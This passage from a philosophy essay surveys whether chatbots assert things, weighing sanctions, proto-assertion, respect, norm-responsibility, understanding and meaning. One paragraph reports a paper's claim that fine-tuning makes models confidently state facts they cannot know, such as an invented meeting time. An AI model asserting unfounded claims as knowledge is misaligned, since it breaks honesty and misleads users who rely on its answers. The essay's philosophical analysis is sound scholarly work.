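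Butlin and Viebahn use the example of a thermometer with a complaints button to show why interests matter for assertion. People who press the button are keeping track of the thermometer's credibility, and the thermometer responds by recalibrating itself. It still does not seem to assert anything, and Butlin and Viebahn infer that this is because complaints are not bad for it.

The example shows that tracking and sensitivity are not enough. It is weaker evidence that the thermometer fails to assert because it lacks interests, since it lacks so much else. Williams and Bayne point out that it cannot defend or explain its readings, and cannot switch from reporting to asking or pretending. We could test the importance of interests by imagining a thermometer that feels distress whenever somebody presses the button, but is otherwise unchanged. It would meet every condition on sanctions, but it seems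 hardly any closer to asserting something. Butlin and Viebahn can accept this, since they say only that sanctions are necessary. But then our intuition that the original thermometer asserts nothing gives them little support, because we would have the same intuition if it had interests.

People with nothing to lose are another test of the requirement that speakers be open to sanction. A dying woman tells her nephew where she buried the silver, knowing that she will be dead before he digs. She makes an assertion, though he can't penalise her later if it is false. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that she is still the kind of speaker whom listeners can sanction, and that it would be bad for her if he disbelieved her now. This reply seems fair, but it makes the requirement about a speaker's general vulnerability to sanction, not the risk attached to each assertion.

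Listeners have good reasons to want speakers who have something to lose. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum post, argues that identical texts by two people can deserve different reactions if different thinking produced them, and that people should stake some reputation on what they assert publicly. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) defines an agent as accountable to a group of people if they can request information about its actions, discuss this information with it and sanction it. He finds that today's AI too often meets none of these conditions, and looks for ways to make it more accountable. Butlin and Viebahn's argument implies that better complaint procedures would not make a chatbot an asserter unless it also had interests.

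*The Polite Liar* (2025) takes the opposite view of current systems. If a model without access to a calendar produces "The meeting is at 3 PM", the paper counts this as an assertion and a claim to knowledge, and therefore as a breach of the norms. It argues that fine-tuning on human feedback makes such breaches systematic. This view fits how a user would naturally take the sentence, and explains why she would feel let down if there were no meeting. But it assumes that the norms apply to the model. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, whoever offered her a chatbot that answers questions about calendars it cannot read is at fault.

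### Toddlers and proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne think a better explanation for the mixed verdict on sanctions is that chatbots are partway to being asserters. A father asks his small daughter what she did today, and she says "Zoo!" He infers that she went to the zoo. She may have only a hazy idea of what a zoo is and little idea of what he already believes, and she isn't protecting her reputation. It seems wrong to say that she has asserted that she went to the zoo just as her older brother would, but also wrong to say that she hasn't asserted it at all. Similarly, a child who manages a few hesitant steps is partway to walking.

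Williams and Bayne call chatbots proto-asserters, meaning that they have only some of the features of an asserter, or have them only to a limited degree. They classify chatbots this way partly because chatbots switch between apparently different speech acts, such as reporting, warning, asking and pretending. Chatbots also behave somewhat as listeners expect asserters to behave. Unlike a talking clock, they defend claims, explain their reasons, usually avoid blatant contradiction, and retract claims that turn out to be unsupported.

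Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that anyone can perform a speech act "in part, or to some degree". A bet, for example, seems to be either on or off. Williams and Bayne reply that children acquire the abilities behind assertion piecemeal and are unlikely to cross a sharp line at a particular moment. This gives good support to their main claim that the capacity for assertion comes in degrees, but it does not show that a single sentence can be partly asserted. A teenager's ability to understand contracts grows gradually, but each contract she signs may still be either valid or void.

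The comparison also raises a question about which features matter most:

| Speaker or device | Do listeners track its credibility? | Is it sensitive to this? | Is losing credibility bad for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toddler | Loosely | Hardly, but she learns from correction | Disputed |
| Chatbot | Yes | Perhaps, through fine-tuning | Probably not |
| Self-recalibrating thermometer | Yes | Yes | No |

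Williams and Bayne hold that there is no robust sense in which losing credibility is bad for young children. This is doubtful, because a toddler who cries "Hurt!" and isn't believed doesn't get help. She has interests but can't look after her credibility. A chatbot is closer to the reverse, since training has tuned it to people's judgements of its answers, but it may have no interests.

If interests are essential, the toddler is on her way to being bound by the norms of assertion and the chatbot is not, however well it argues. If interests are only one feature among many, the chatbot's fluency can make up for lacking them. Counting features cannot settle whether interests are essential, and Williams and Bayne do not say how many features, or which ones, make something a proto-asserter. They do explain why their view need not include the thermometer, which has little more than a function and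 a response to complaints.

Their view has the sensible consequence that users can apply the norms to a chatbot's answers, and correct them, without blaming the chatbot. In the same way, a parent corrects a toddler who calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur but does not accuse her of negligence.

### Whether theories of assertion are too human-centred

Perhaps chatbots fail the usual tests for assertion because philosophers designed the tests around people. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) discuss an imaginary bank program, SmartCredit, which gives a customer, Lucie, a credit score of 550, after which the bank refuses her a mortgage. It is natural to describe the program as saying that her credit is poor. According to Williams and Bayne, Cappelen and Dever call existing theories of assertion "parochial" and expect that philosophers could abstract from the human details to find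 a notion of assertion that fits such systems.

Williams and Bayne are unconvinced. They argue that someone would have to construct the more abstract theory and show that it is better than the existing ones, and they note that Cappelen and Dever attempt neither.

The charge is plausible against some theories. On Paul Grice's account, a speaker who asserts something intends the hearer to form a belief, to recognise this intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition. Williams and Bayne note that such theories may demand too much even of ordinary adults. If so, a chatbot's lack of these intentions is little reason to deny that it makes assertions. The charge is less plausible against Butlin and Viebahn, who require that an asserter be vulnerable to penalties. This requirement doesn't mention a human body, brain or language, and a Martian could meet it, as could a future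 machine that cared about something. Cappelen and Dever would have to show that vulnerability to penalties is incidental to human assertion, as breathing is, and doesn't help to sustain the practice. Graham's work suggests that penalties do help to sustain it, although in the case of the departures board they fall on the people who run it.

If we no longer require a speaker to have complex intentions, interests, or any grasp of norms, a fuel gauge will count as asserting that the tank is full. Cappelen and Dever's approach also needs a reason to stop abstracting before that point.

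Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, without revising theories of meaning, that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe. The chatbot is a prop in this game, like a cardboard box that children pretend is a fire engine. This view naturally suggests that norms of assertion apply only within the game. A user who misses her train because a chatbot gave the wrong time will feel that more than a pretend rule has been broken, but Mallory can explain her loss by comparing the chatbot to a scientific instrument that gave a bad reading. Williams and Bayne's objection is harder to answer. Mallory sees no deep difference in linguistic ability between a chatbot and a calculator, only that the chatbot is a better prop, and this seems to ignore that a chatbot can do much more of what speakers do.

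### The argument from respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models cannot assert anything because they cannot respect the people they talk to. He uses "assertion" in a narrow sense, for the way in which people typically pass on knowledge by giving their word. His argument runs as follows:

1. Being a cooperative speaker requires discursive respect.
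2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that the best examples of human assertion do.
5. This ability requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present-day language models cannot make assertions.

A speaker has discursive respect if she is disposed to give her listener's conversational goal its proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. If a stranger with a pram asks the way to the station, a respectful speaker makes sure her directions are right and mentions that the lift there is out of order. Almotahari adapts the idea from Stephen Darwall, who distinguishes such respect from admiration. You can admire someone's knowledge of stamps without acting any differently, but respect limits what you are prepared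 to do. The term "cooperative" comes from Grice, for whom cooperative speakers try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear.

Almotahari argues from reciprocity that language models lack discursive respect. If two people are carrying a sofa downstairs and one keeps checking that the other has her footing, she ought to look out for him too, or she is taking advantage of him. Conversation is also a joint activity, so if a chatbot had discursive respect for us, we would owe it respect in return. Almotahari holds that we owe present-day language models no such respect, and concludes that they have none for us.

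Almotahari uses this to answer a challenge from Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes it over the same loudspeaker. Passengers learn about the delay either way. One could call the computer's announcement a "quasi-assertion" and add that the employee's beliefs and intentions make no difference to how passengers gain knowledge. Almotahari replies that if quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, language models are incapable of it, and if it doesn't, it is a different way of passing on knowledge, perhaps more like that of a reliable clock.

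The appeal to reciprocity is the weakest part of the argument. It bases a claim about what a chatbot is like on what we owe it, but anyone who wonders whether chatbots respect us will also wonder whether we owe them anything. Almotahari could reply that we are already confident that we owe them nothing, since we close the window mid-conversation without feeling rude. But we may be confident only because we assume that chatbots have no attitudes towards us. If so, the argument from respect depends on that assumption and adds little to the older argument that chatbots cannot assert because they lack beliefs and intentions.

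The definition of discursive respect has a similar problem. Fine-tuning disposes chatbots to fit their answers to what the user is trying to find out. If this disposition is enough to give the user's goal its proper weight, chatbots have discursive respect. If giving it proper weight requires real deliberation, Almotahari must again rely on the claim that chatbots do not deliberate.

Almotahari requires only the ability to cooperate, not actual cooperation, so uncooperative people are less of a problem for him than they seem. A hostile witness who answers a lawyer's questions truthfully only because she fears prison still asserts things, and she has that ability. But Almotahari admits that his narrow use of "assertion" is partly a decision about terminology. If his argument succeeds, it shows that chatbots do not give us their word. It leaves open whether they assert things under the working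 definition, which requires only presenting something as true.

### Following norms and owning them

Chatbots behave in many ways as the norms of assertion require. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton distinguishes norm-sensitivity from norm-responsibility and attributes only norm-sensitivity to language models. A system is norm-sensitive if it has learned to follow norms and to adjust when it breaks them. An agent is norm-responsible if it recognises that the norms bind it, treats what it says as its own commitment, and answers for it.

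Suppose a chatbot names Sydney as the capital of Australia. When a user corrects it, it apologises and changes its answer to Canberra. If the user asks again in a new conversation, it may still name Sydney. Leighton takes this to show that the chatbot adjusted its output without owning the mistake.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. A woman with severe amnesia might accept the same correction in the morning and repeat her mistake in the afternoon. Her forgetting would show that her commitment did not last, but she could still have had one in the morning.

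Leighton's discussion of inconsistency is more persuasive. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer (chain of thought). Through such reasoning, a model may conclude in one conversation that an action is right and in another that it is wrong, with nothing pushing it to reconcile the two. To be norm-responsible, he argues, it would have to recognize its earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as a constraint on what it says later, and resolve conflicts by defending, revising or retracting a claim. Giving the model a memory is not enough, because it may retrieve an old statement and treat it as just more text.

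But a machine might come to keep a record of its claims, notice when a new one conflicts with an old one, and withdraw one of them with a reason. Leighton restricts his argument to current architectures, which suggests that such a machine could own its claims. Yet he also holds that the gap is conceptual and that better training will not close it, because responsibility requires self-awareness. If so, forgetful or inconsistent behaviour is at best indirect evidence that a system cannot be responsible for its claims, and keeping track of them and correcting them would not prove that it can.

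The distinction between norm-sensitivity and responsibility is still useful. Williams and Bayne's evidence that chatbots defend and retract their claims is evidence of norm-sensitivity, which everyone in this debate can accept. The dispute is over whether assertion requires something more, such as interests or ownership, and whether that comes in degrees. Leighton thinks responsibility differs from sensitivity in kind. This is hard to accept without qualification, since toddlers presumably come to own what they say over several years.

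Apologies are a good test case because people often own a mistake by apologising. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that a chatbot able to assert things might still be unable to apologise, because apologising requires agency, a certain social standing, and attitudes about oneself as the wrongdoer. The paper also expresses more doubt than Williams and Bayne do that chatbots have anything like beliefs. If the paper is right, the chatbot's "I apologize" in the Canberra case is not an apology, though it may be a useful sign that the answer has changed.

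*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) draws on the tradition of Brandom, who describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping, in which each person keeps track of what the others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to claim. Users keep score of a chatbot's outputs in this way, but according to the paper, the chatbot does not keep score in return, so the norms of assertion cannot bind it as they bind a participant. A critic could reply that chatbots often point out when a user contradicts himself, which looks very much like keeping score. The paper's conclusion therefore holds only if scorekeeping requires more than this.

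It may at least be possible to find out which norm a system's outputs fit. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) represents each norm as a table A(s, u), which is 1 if a speaker in state s may utter u and 0 otherwise. The paper's model speaker, Robin, has some chance of uttering u in state s exactly when A(s, u) = 1. Suppose Robin believes that Lyon is the capital of France, but her evidence points to Paris. The belief norm permits her to say Lyon and forbids her to say Paris, while the justification norm permits Paris and forbids Lyon. If she is reading aloud from a card, she may say whatever is printed on it. These differences make it possible to tell the norms apart by behaviour. But a system whose behaviour matched one of the tables perfectly might still be only norm-sensitive in Leighton's sense.

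### A norm written for machines

*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich 2026) proposes a norm for AI systems, whereas the arguments above start from norms that already govern people. Under this norm, a system should assert or deny something in high-stakes matters only if it can supply a certificate of its entitlement to do so that others can check and contest. Otherwise it should abstain. The proposal is inspired by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer's view that we may assert a mathematical statement only if we have a proof of it.

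Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's chatbot whether a drug is safe in pregnancy. Under Jülich's rule, the chatbot may answer "yes" or "no" only if it can produce evidence that she can examine, and its confidence in the answer is not enough. The rule is stricter than the truth norm because it forbids even a true answer without such evidence. The rule does not require the chatbot to have interests, respect or a sense of ownership, because developers can build the rule into the system and the hospital can refuse to buy one that lacks it. An answer that meets the rule may still be false if the study behind it is flawed, but the doctor can then find the study and challenge it.

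## Arguments on whether function or assertion requires understanding

Assertion may require understanding even if function does not. To understand a sentence is to grasp what it means and what follows from it. Someone who understands "Paris is the capital of France" can work out that Lyon is not the capital. A hospital could build Jülich's rule into a chatbot without deciding whether the chatbot understands the word "pregnancy", but many people would want to decide that before agreeing that the chatbot had told the doctor anything.

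### The honeybee's dance

A honeybee that has found a good patch of flowers flies home and dances on the upright surface of the comb. She runs forward while waggling her body, circles back and runs again. The angle between her run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, and a longer run means the food is farther away. If she runs 40 degrees to the right of straight up, the bees that follow her dance fly out 40 degrees to the right of the sun.

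Graham describes the function of the waggle dance as to "induce true belief" about where to find food. He sensibly puts the phrase in quotation marks, since it is doubtful that bees believe things as people do. The etiological account requires only that accurate dances helped to feed earlier hives, not that bees have beliefs. A dance that points the wrong way has failed even if no bee can grasp a proposition such as "There are flowers 800 metres to the south".

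Hearts also have a function without understanding anything, but the bees' dance is a better comparison for a sentence because, unlike a heartbeat, it is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains how Millikan accounts for this. Each angle and length of run in the dance maps to a place where the food has to be if the dance is to help the hive. The bees only have to dance and fly in accordance with this mapping, and they don't have to know that it exists.

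Written words can have a function in a similar way. Suppose a two-year-old wears a bracelet that reads "Allergic to penicillin". She can't read, but the words are supposed to be true of her, and they fail if her parents picked up another child's bracelet by mistake. Her parents chose these words and understood them, whereas nobody chose the chatbot's sentence about Paris. But a signal can have a function without an author who understood it, as the dance does, since nobody needs to understand the dance.

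People usually benefit from a sentence by understanding it, whereas bees benefit from a dance by flying where it points. If nobody could read, chatbot answers would help no one, and their usefulness to readers could not explain why companies keep supplying them. So understanding by users and raters, rather than by the chatbot, may well be part of the history that gives the answers their function.

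### The understanding objection

The objection that Williams and Bayne discuss under this name concerns assertion only:

1. A speaker can assert something only if she understands the sentence she utters.
2. Chatbots do not understand the sentences they produce.
3. So chatbots do not assert anything.

The first premise is intuitively plausible. Suppose a tourist in Budapest repeats a Hungarian sentence that a friend taught her as a joke, without knowing that it means "The hotel is on fire". People may run outside, but she has not claimed that the hotel is on fire.

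Yet people often assert things that they only half understand. A driver tells her boss that her alternator has failed, because the mechanic said so, though she couldn't pick out an alternator from a row of engine parts. She has still made an assertion, and it is false if the battery is to blame. The first premise is therefore plausible only if partial understanding is enough for assertion. The second premise must then be that chatbots lack even the driver's slight grasp of what she is talking about.

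John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment (1980) is the best-known argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese writing. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes, and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. According to Searle, the man is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he still understands no Chinese.

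Critics often reply that the man is only one part of a system. A single brain cell doesn't understand Chinese either, but the man, the book and the slips together might. Searle answers that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the slips meant. A critic can insist that the memorised rules now form a second system, which understands Chinese though the man does not. This sounds strange, but memorising such a book would also be strange, so our intuitions about the case are probably unreliable.

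Williams and Bayne set Searle's argument aside because they assume that anyone who takes AI assertion seriously already accepts one of the replies to it. This is a reasonable way to limit a paper, but it gives readers who find Searle convincing no reason to change their minds.

Searle's argument does not, however, show that functions require understanding. Suppose the people outside ask the room about train times, and keep paying the man because the answers help them catch their trains. The room's answers then have the function of being right, for much the same reason as the bee's dance does, even if nothing in the room understands Chinese.

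### Learning meaning from text alone

Searle's argument applies to every program, however it was produced. Bender and Koller (2020) argue more narrowly, in *Climbing towards NLU*, that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, even in principle. They use "form" to mean the marks and sounds of a language, and "meaning" to mean roughly the link between these and what speakers use them to communicate.

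Bender and Koller imagine two people on separate desert islands who message each other through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. It gets by as long as the messages are small talk. One day the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and that she has some sticks, and asks what to do. Bender and Koller think the octopus could not help her, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

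Today's chatbots would offer the islander plenty of suggestions. This does not refute Bender and Koller, who can reply that the chatbots' training text contains advice about bears, so the chatbots have merely eavesdropped for longer. But if Bender and Koller can give this reply to every good answer, the islander's emergency no longer tests understanding.

Grindrod disputes the inference from what the training data contain to what a system can learn from them, because statistical analysis can uncover things that nobody recorded. Some early language systems represented each word by a vector, calculated from the words that tend to occur near it. In one of them, the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" was about the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen", although nobody had labelled any word as masculine or feminine. So a system that receives only patterns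 of words may still learn something about their meanings. Grindrod recognises a harder version of the worry, which is that however much a system learns about how "queen" relates to other words, it may have no access to the relation between the word and actual queens.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English, and whose writings match ours statistically, but whose words mean very different things. A model trained on that community's writings would plausibly end up with the same weights as a model trained on our writings, and produce the same outputs, so what the words stand for would have made no difference to it.

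The comparison is forceful, but people fail the same test for much of what they know from books. A student who has only read about Aristotle would have learned the same sentences if all her books had used his name for some other philosopher but otherwise contained the same words. We still think that she refers to Aristotle and understands what she says about him. Her advantage over the model is that she learned words such as "man", "beard" and "book" partly by seeing the things themselves, and can use them to make sense of the rest. The test therefore counts against systems with no contact at all between words and things, but not against every word learned from text.

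Many current systems have some contact of this kind. Williams and Bayne point out that most of the leading ones now process images, sound and video as well as text, and conclude that objections based on text-only training "evaporate". The example of the imaginary community supports their conclusion for some words. If its members used "red" for blue things, their photographs captioned "red" would show blue things, so what the word stands for would affect the weights of a model trained on those photographs.

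But captions help much less with words like "mortgage" or "Thursday". Hattiangadi and Schoubye would also object that software turns pictures into numbers just as it does text, and that nothing in the numbers shows whether they encode sentences, proteins or the brain activity of a fish. This objection seems to prove too much, because the signals from a person's eye to her brain don't carry a label either. Training on images does not answer Searle, who would say that the man in the room could receive numbers from a camera without knowing what they were. But the premise that Bender and Koller's argument needs does not hold for systems trained this way.

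### Whether the outputs mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main conclusion is that language models' outputs are meaningless, which is more radical than the understanding objection. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models cannot have such intentions. If they are right, there may be a problem for function as well as assertion. An answer that means nothing cannot be true or false, so it is hard to see how it could be supposed to be true.

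Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees a cricket bat caught in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they assume she means the cricket bat. Most people would still judge that what she said is false. Her intention fixes what "bat" meant, even though her listeners reasonably interpreted it differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue more generally that any set of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to connect her words to the conventions of one of them. This requirement is weak, since Sita meets it if her thought about the animal leads her to use the word.

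In support of the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model assigns the letters "bat" the same number whether the text is about animals or sport. This is true of the model's input but misleading about the rest of its processing. As Grindrod describes, current models repeatedly adjust each word's vector based on the words around it. By the later stages, "bat" has different vectors in a passage about caves and a passage about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the adjusted vectors are also open to many interpretations, but this repeats the argument from the imaginary community and no longer relies on the ambiguity of "bat".

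Grindrod rejects the first premise. He takes from Emma Borg the point that conventions may originate in speakers' intentions even if not every later use of a word requires an intention. He then looks for theories on which a word can get its meaning from an existing practice. Gareth Evans distinguished between producers and consumers of a name. Producers know the thing named and can correct what others say about it. Consumers adopt the name along with information that producers have supplied. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that chatbots are consumers of every name they use, and so rely on people more completely than any person relies on others. He has to modify Evans's view, because Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the practice.

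Millikan's theory needs less modification. She treats words much as she treats the indicative mood, so a use of a word has its meaning because it descends from earlier uses that benefited speakers and hearers. Grindrod argues that a chatbot's words also descend from such uses, because training makes the model sensitive to the purposes for which people have used those words.

The dispute then depends on whether inheriting a word requires an intention. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, whom Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, imagine Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact, Gödel proved it. Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim, she says something false about him, not something true about Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen think she refers to Peano because she got the name from people who use it for him. A language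 model also gets the name from such people.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from Saul Kripke. Someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. He too got the name from people who use it for the emperor, but he no longer uses it that way because he doesn't intend to. The example shows that an intention can break the link between a name and its usual bearer, but not that the link needs another intention to maintain it. A system with no intentions would never break the link. Mandelkern and Linzen seem to have the stronger argument on this point.

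Even if they do, they have shown only that the outputs have meaning. The words on the child's bracelet also have meaning, though the bracelet understands nothing, so this reply does not answer the understanding objection.

AI outputs may not need meaning of their own to have functions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that readers give outputs an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. In their example, a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. The user takes "bat" to refer to the animal, because otherwise the answer would be absurd. A rater during training would read it the same way, and her approval would strengthen the chatbot's tendency to give answers that are true on that reading. Training could therefore give answers the function of being true as readers ordinarily take them. "A penguin is a mammal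 and can fly" would fail at that function, whatever the words mean in themselves.

### Make-believe

Mallory agrees that the outputs are meaningless, and offers his make-believe view to explain how people can still talk to chatbots sensibly. He cites three familiar reasons for the outputs' lack of meaning: the words lack the right causal or social connections to things, chatbots lack communicative intentions, and chatbots do not follow conventions. The third reason draws on David Lewis's idea that following a convention requires being able to do otherwise. Driving on the left therefore counts as a convention, unlike the beating of one's heart.

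Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. In the role of a therapist, it turned people's remarks into questions and asked how things made them feel. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that a simple program could produce delusions in normal people. Mallory finds this implausible. If she had believed the machine was a person, she should have been amazed to meet a new form of intelligent life, and perhaps uneasy about switching it off at night. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was absorbed in the exchange, as people are at the theatre, and didn't want a colleague watching while she typed about her private life.

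Make-believe can also be informative. People treat a calculator as if it answered questions, and they learn from it because what it displays matches correct arithmetic. Friends can treat a Ouija board the same way, but nothing connects its messages to the facts. So Mallory can say that "Siri says the film is on at eight" is literally false but still a good way to tell someone the time. For the same reason, a thing can have a function even if people engage in make-believe about it. A toy thermometer in a doll's house is only supposed to look right, but a real one is supposed to match the temperature even if its owner imagines that it talks to her.

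Mallory prefers his account, on which users are pretending, because it is kinder to them than supposing that they are all deluded. But if Grindrod is right, there is a third explanation. The words may mean what they usually mean, and users may read them as they read a departures board, without pretending or being deluded. Mallory can rule this out only by relying on the theories that make the outputs meaningless in the first place.

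He also admits that someone who argues with a bot on social media, believing it is a person, isn't playing any game. Suppose she reads the correct date of an election in the bot's messages and believes it. Mallory leaves open whether she then knows the date, but she has reached the same true belief as a user who knows that it is a bot, and apparently by the same means, reading. This makes it doubtful that pretence is what allows people to learn from chatbots.

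### Understanding through inference

A more direct reply to the understanding objection is that chatbots partly understand their words because they handle the inferences in which those words occur. Someone who knows what "Monday" means can infer from "Today is Monday" that tomorrow is Tuesday, and perhaps there is little more to know. Williams and Bayne argue that grasping mathematical, moral and theoretical words, such as "infinity", "permissible" and "gene", depends mainly on such inferences and much less on the senses. Blind people partly understand even "red", since they know that red is a colour, that ripe tomatoes are red, and that nothing can be red and green all over. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) go further and propose Brandom's theory of meaning as a general framework for understanding language models. On this theory, meaning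 consists in inferences and not primarily in words standing for things.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that making the right inferences is not enough to mean even "and". A person who understands the word will infer "It is cold and wet" from "It is cold" and "It is wet", and will infer each shorter sentence from the longer one. But an electrical circuit that switches on a lamp only when both of its inputs are on has the same structure, and the circuit doesn't mean "and" by anything. The pattern amounts to "and" only if the items it connects are already claims that can be true or false, and according to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a model's outputs are not. This reply depends on their earlier argument that outputs are meaningless, so it gives no new reason for doubt to someone who rejected that argument.

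Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, raises a more troubling objection, because he shares Brandom's view of meaning. On that view, an inference is something a speaker can make correctly or incorrectly and has to answer for, so it is more than producing the right sentence after another. Sambrotta uses a distinction Brandom developed from Ludwig Wittgenstein, between following a rule and behaving in a way that happens to fit it, and thinks language models only do the latter. Fine-tuning does not change this, in his view, because it adjusts the probabilities of words without making the model responsive to norms as norms. He therefore denies that chatbots are even partway to asserting things, and calls their outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although nobody takes on the commitments.

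Small children pose a difficulty for Sambrotta's view. A toddler who calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur may learn to use the right word long before she understands that she made a mistake. Adults treat her as answerable for her words before she can answer for them, and this is partly how she learns to do so. If being treated this way makes someone a participant, it is unclear why people couldn't treat chatbots the same way. If the child has to contribute something of her own from the start, Sambrotta needs to explain what it is, because "responsiveness to norms as norms" only names it.

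If he is right, understanding is also no longer a separate requirement. A chatbot would fail to understand because it cannot undertake commitments. This is close to what Leighton means by denying that language models are norm-responsible. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, likewise moves the discussion from reference to commitment, arguing that a model may refer to something and still produce falsehoods about it. For example, a chatbot can refer to Ouagadougou and get its population badly wrong.

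Experiments can partly answer whether chatbots grasp their words as well as the driver grasps "alternator". But no experiment on a model's inferences could satisfy Searle or Sambrotta, since they do not deny that a machine might get every inference right.

### Experts and explanations

An assertion may also require understanding its subject, not just the sentence. Jennifer Lackey describes an experienced oncologist, Matilda, whose patient Derek has had scans for abdominal pain. The results arrive on Matilda's day off, so a competent colleague, Nancy, examines them. Before Derek's appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then tells Derek that he has pancreatic cancer.

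Matilda knows that this is true, and she understands the words far better than Derek does, but according to Lackey, she had no right to assert it. Anderson (2020) explains in *Knowledge and Assertion* that Lackey calls Matilda's knowledge "isolated" because she knows nothing else about the diagnosis, and "secondhand" because she has it only from Nancy. An expert's duties may include looking at the results herself, having reasons for preferring one diagnosis to another, and knowing the size and nature of the cancer. Derek can also expect Matilda to justify and explain what she tells him, which she cannot do.

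Carter and Gordon (2011), in *Norms of Assertion*, think Matilda lacks a kind of understanding. They argue that philosophers usually treat the norm of assertion as a question of how much support a speaker has for her claim, and so overlook the quality of that support. If ten colleagues as good as Nancy gave Matilda the same two-word diagnosis, she would be more certain of it but no better able to tell Derek why it wasn't something else.

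In *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, Bird and Hills (2024) reject Lackey's argument. They argue that science depends on a division of labour, so experts must often assert things they know only from other experts. A climate scientist may cite a satellite temperature record without being able to explain how the instruments were calibrated. If she had to understand such details first, she could say very little about her own field.

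This is a good reason to doubt that all expert assertions require understanding, but it does not explain why Matilda seems to let Derek down. Her other duties might explain that. A patient who hears such news needs to ask about treatment and how long he has left, and his doctor should be ready for that conversation. If she had instead given the diagnosis to a clerk who needed it to book a bed, her knowledge would have been just as isolated, yet nobody would object. The demand for understanding therefore seems to come from what Derek needs from his doctor, although a defender of Lackey could say that the norm of assertion itself varies with the listener's needs.

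Understanding is more plausible as a norm of explanation, a norm John Turri has proposed. Suppose a student memorises a good textbook's account of why there are two high tides a day and recites it to her little brother. Every sentence is true, and she knows each one on the book's authority, but she can't answer when he asks why the tides are weaker at half moon. On Turri's proposal, she has broken the norm of explanation even if none of her assertions was improper. She has still explained the tides, and her brother may come to understand them. The norm thus differs from the understanding objection, on which a speaker who doesn't understand her sentence has not asserted anything, even badly.

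Suppose a woman who takes lithium asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. The chatbot correctly answers that she should avoid it because it can raise the level of lithium in her blood, and she takes the advice. If the chatbot's answers have a descriptive function, this one has performed it. It has also done what Graham thinks assertions are for, since it gave her a true belief that benefits her. None of this depends on whether the chatbot understands the word "lithium".

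If the first premise of the understanding objection is true, whether the chatbot has asserted anything does depend on this. On the undemanding reading that the driver's case supports, the chatbot would need only a slight grasp of the word "lithium", and Williams and Bayne think one can partly grasp theoretical terms of this sort through inferences. Searle and Sambrotta hold that the chatbot has asserted nothing, so on their view it cannot have made an assertion without the proper understanding of medicine.

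If the chatbot has made an assertion, it is not quite in Matilda's position. Its information is second-hand, since it comes from what other people wrote, but it need not be isolated, because the chatbot can add, if asked for a reason, that ibuprofen makes the kidneys remove lithium more slowly. But it has not seen the woman's blood tests and doesn't know how well her kidneys work, and an expert with duties like Matilda's would want to check. It is reasonable to require that check of a chatbot that a clinic offers in place of a doctor, but less reasonable to require it of one that only replaces the leaflet in the box, which gives everyone the same warning.

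The chatbot's remark about the kidneys might still be like the student's account of the tides. A further question could test this. Suppose the woman mentions that she took some ibuprofen yesterday, and that she has had a stomach bug for two days and can't keep water down. Someone who understood the explanation would see that this is urgent, because dehydration also makes lithium build up. A chatbot that made the connection without a hint would have done better than the student, unless it was only reciting a longer passage from its training text that included the same warning.

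## Arguments on what an opaque training history does to functions

An outsider often cannot check whether a chatbot recited its warning about dehydration from its training text, because the company has not published that text. This secrecy also makes it harder to tell what the chatbot's answers are supposed to do. On an etiological theory, their function depends on what training favoured, which the public may not know. On a design theory, it depends on what the makers intended, but they may understand their product too poorly to have intended anything about its parts.

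### Secret, untraceable and unreadable

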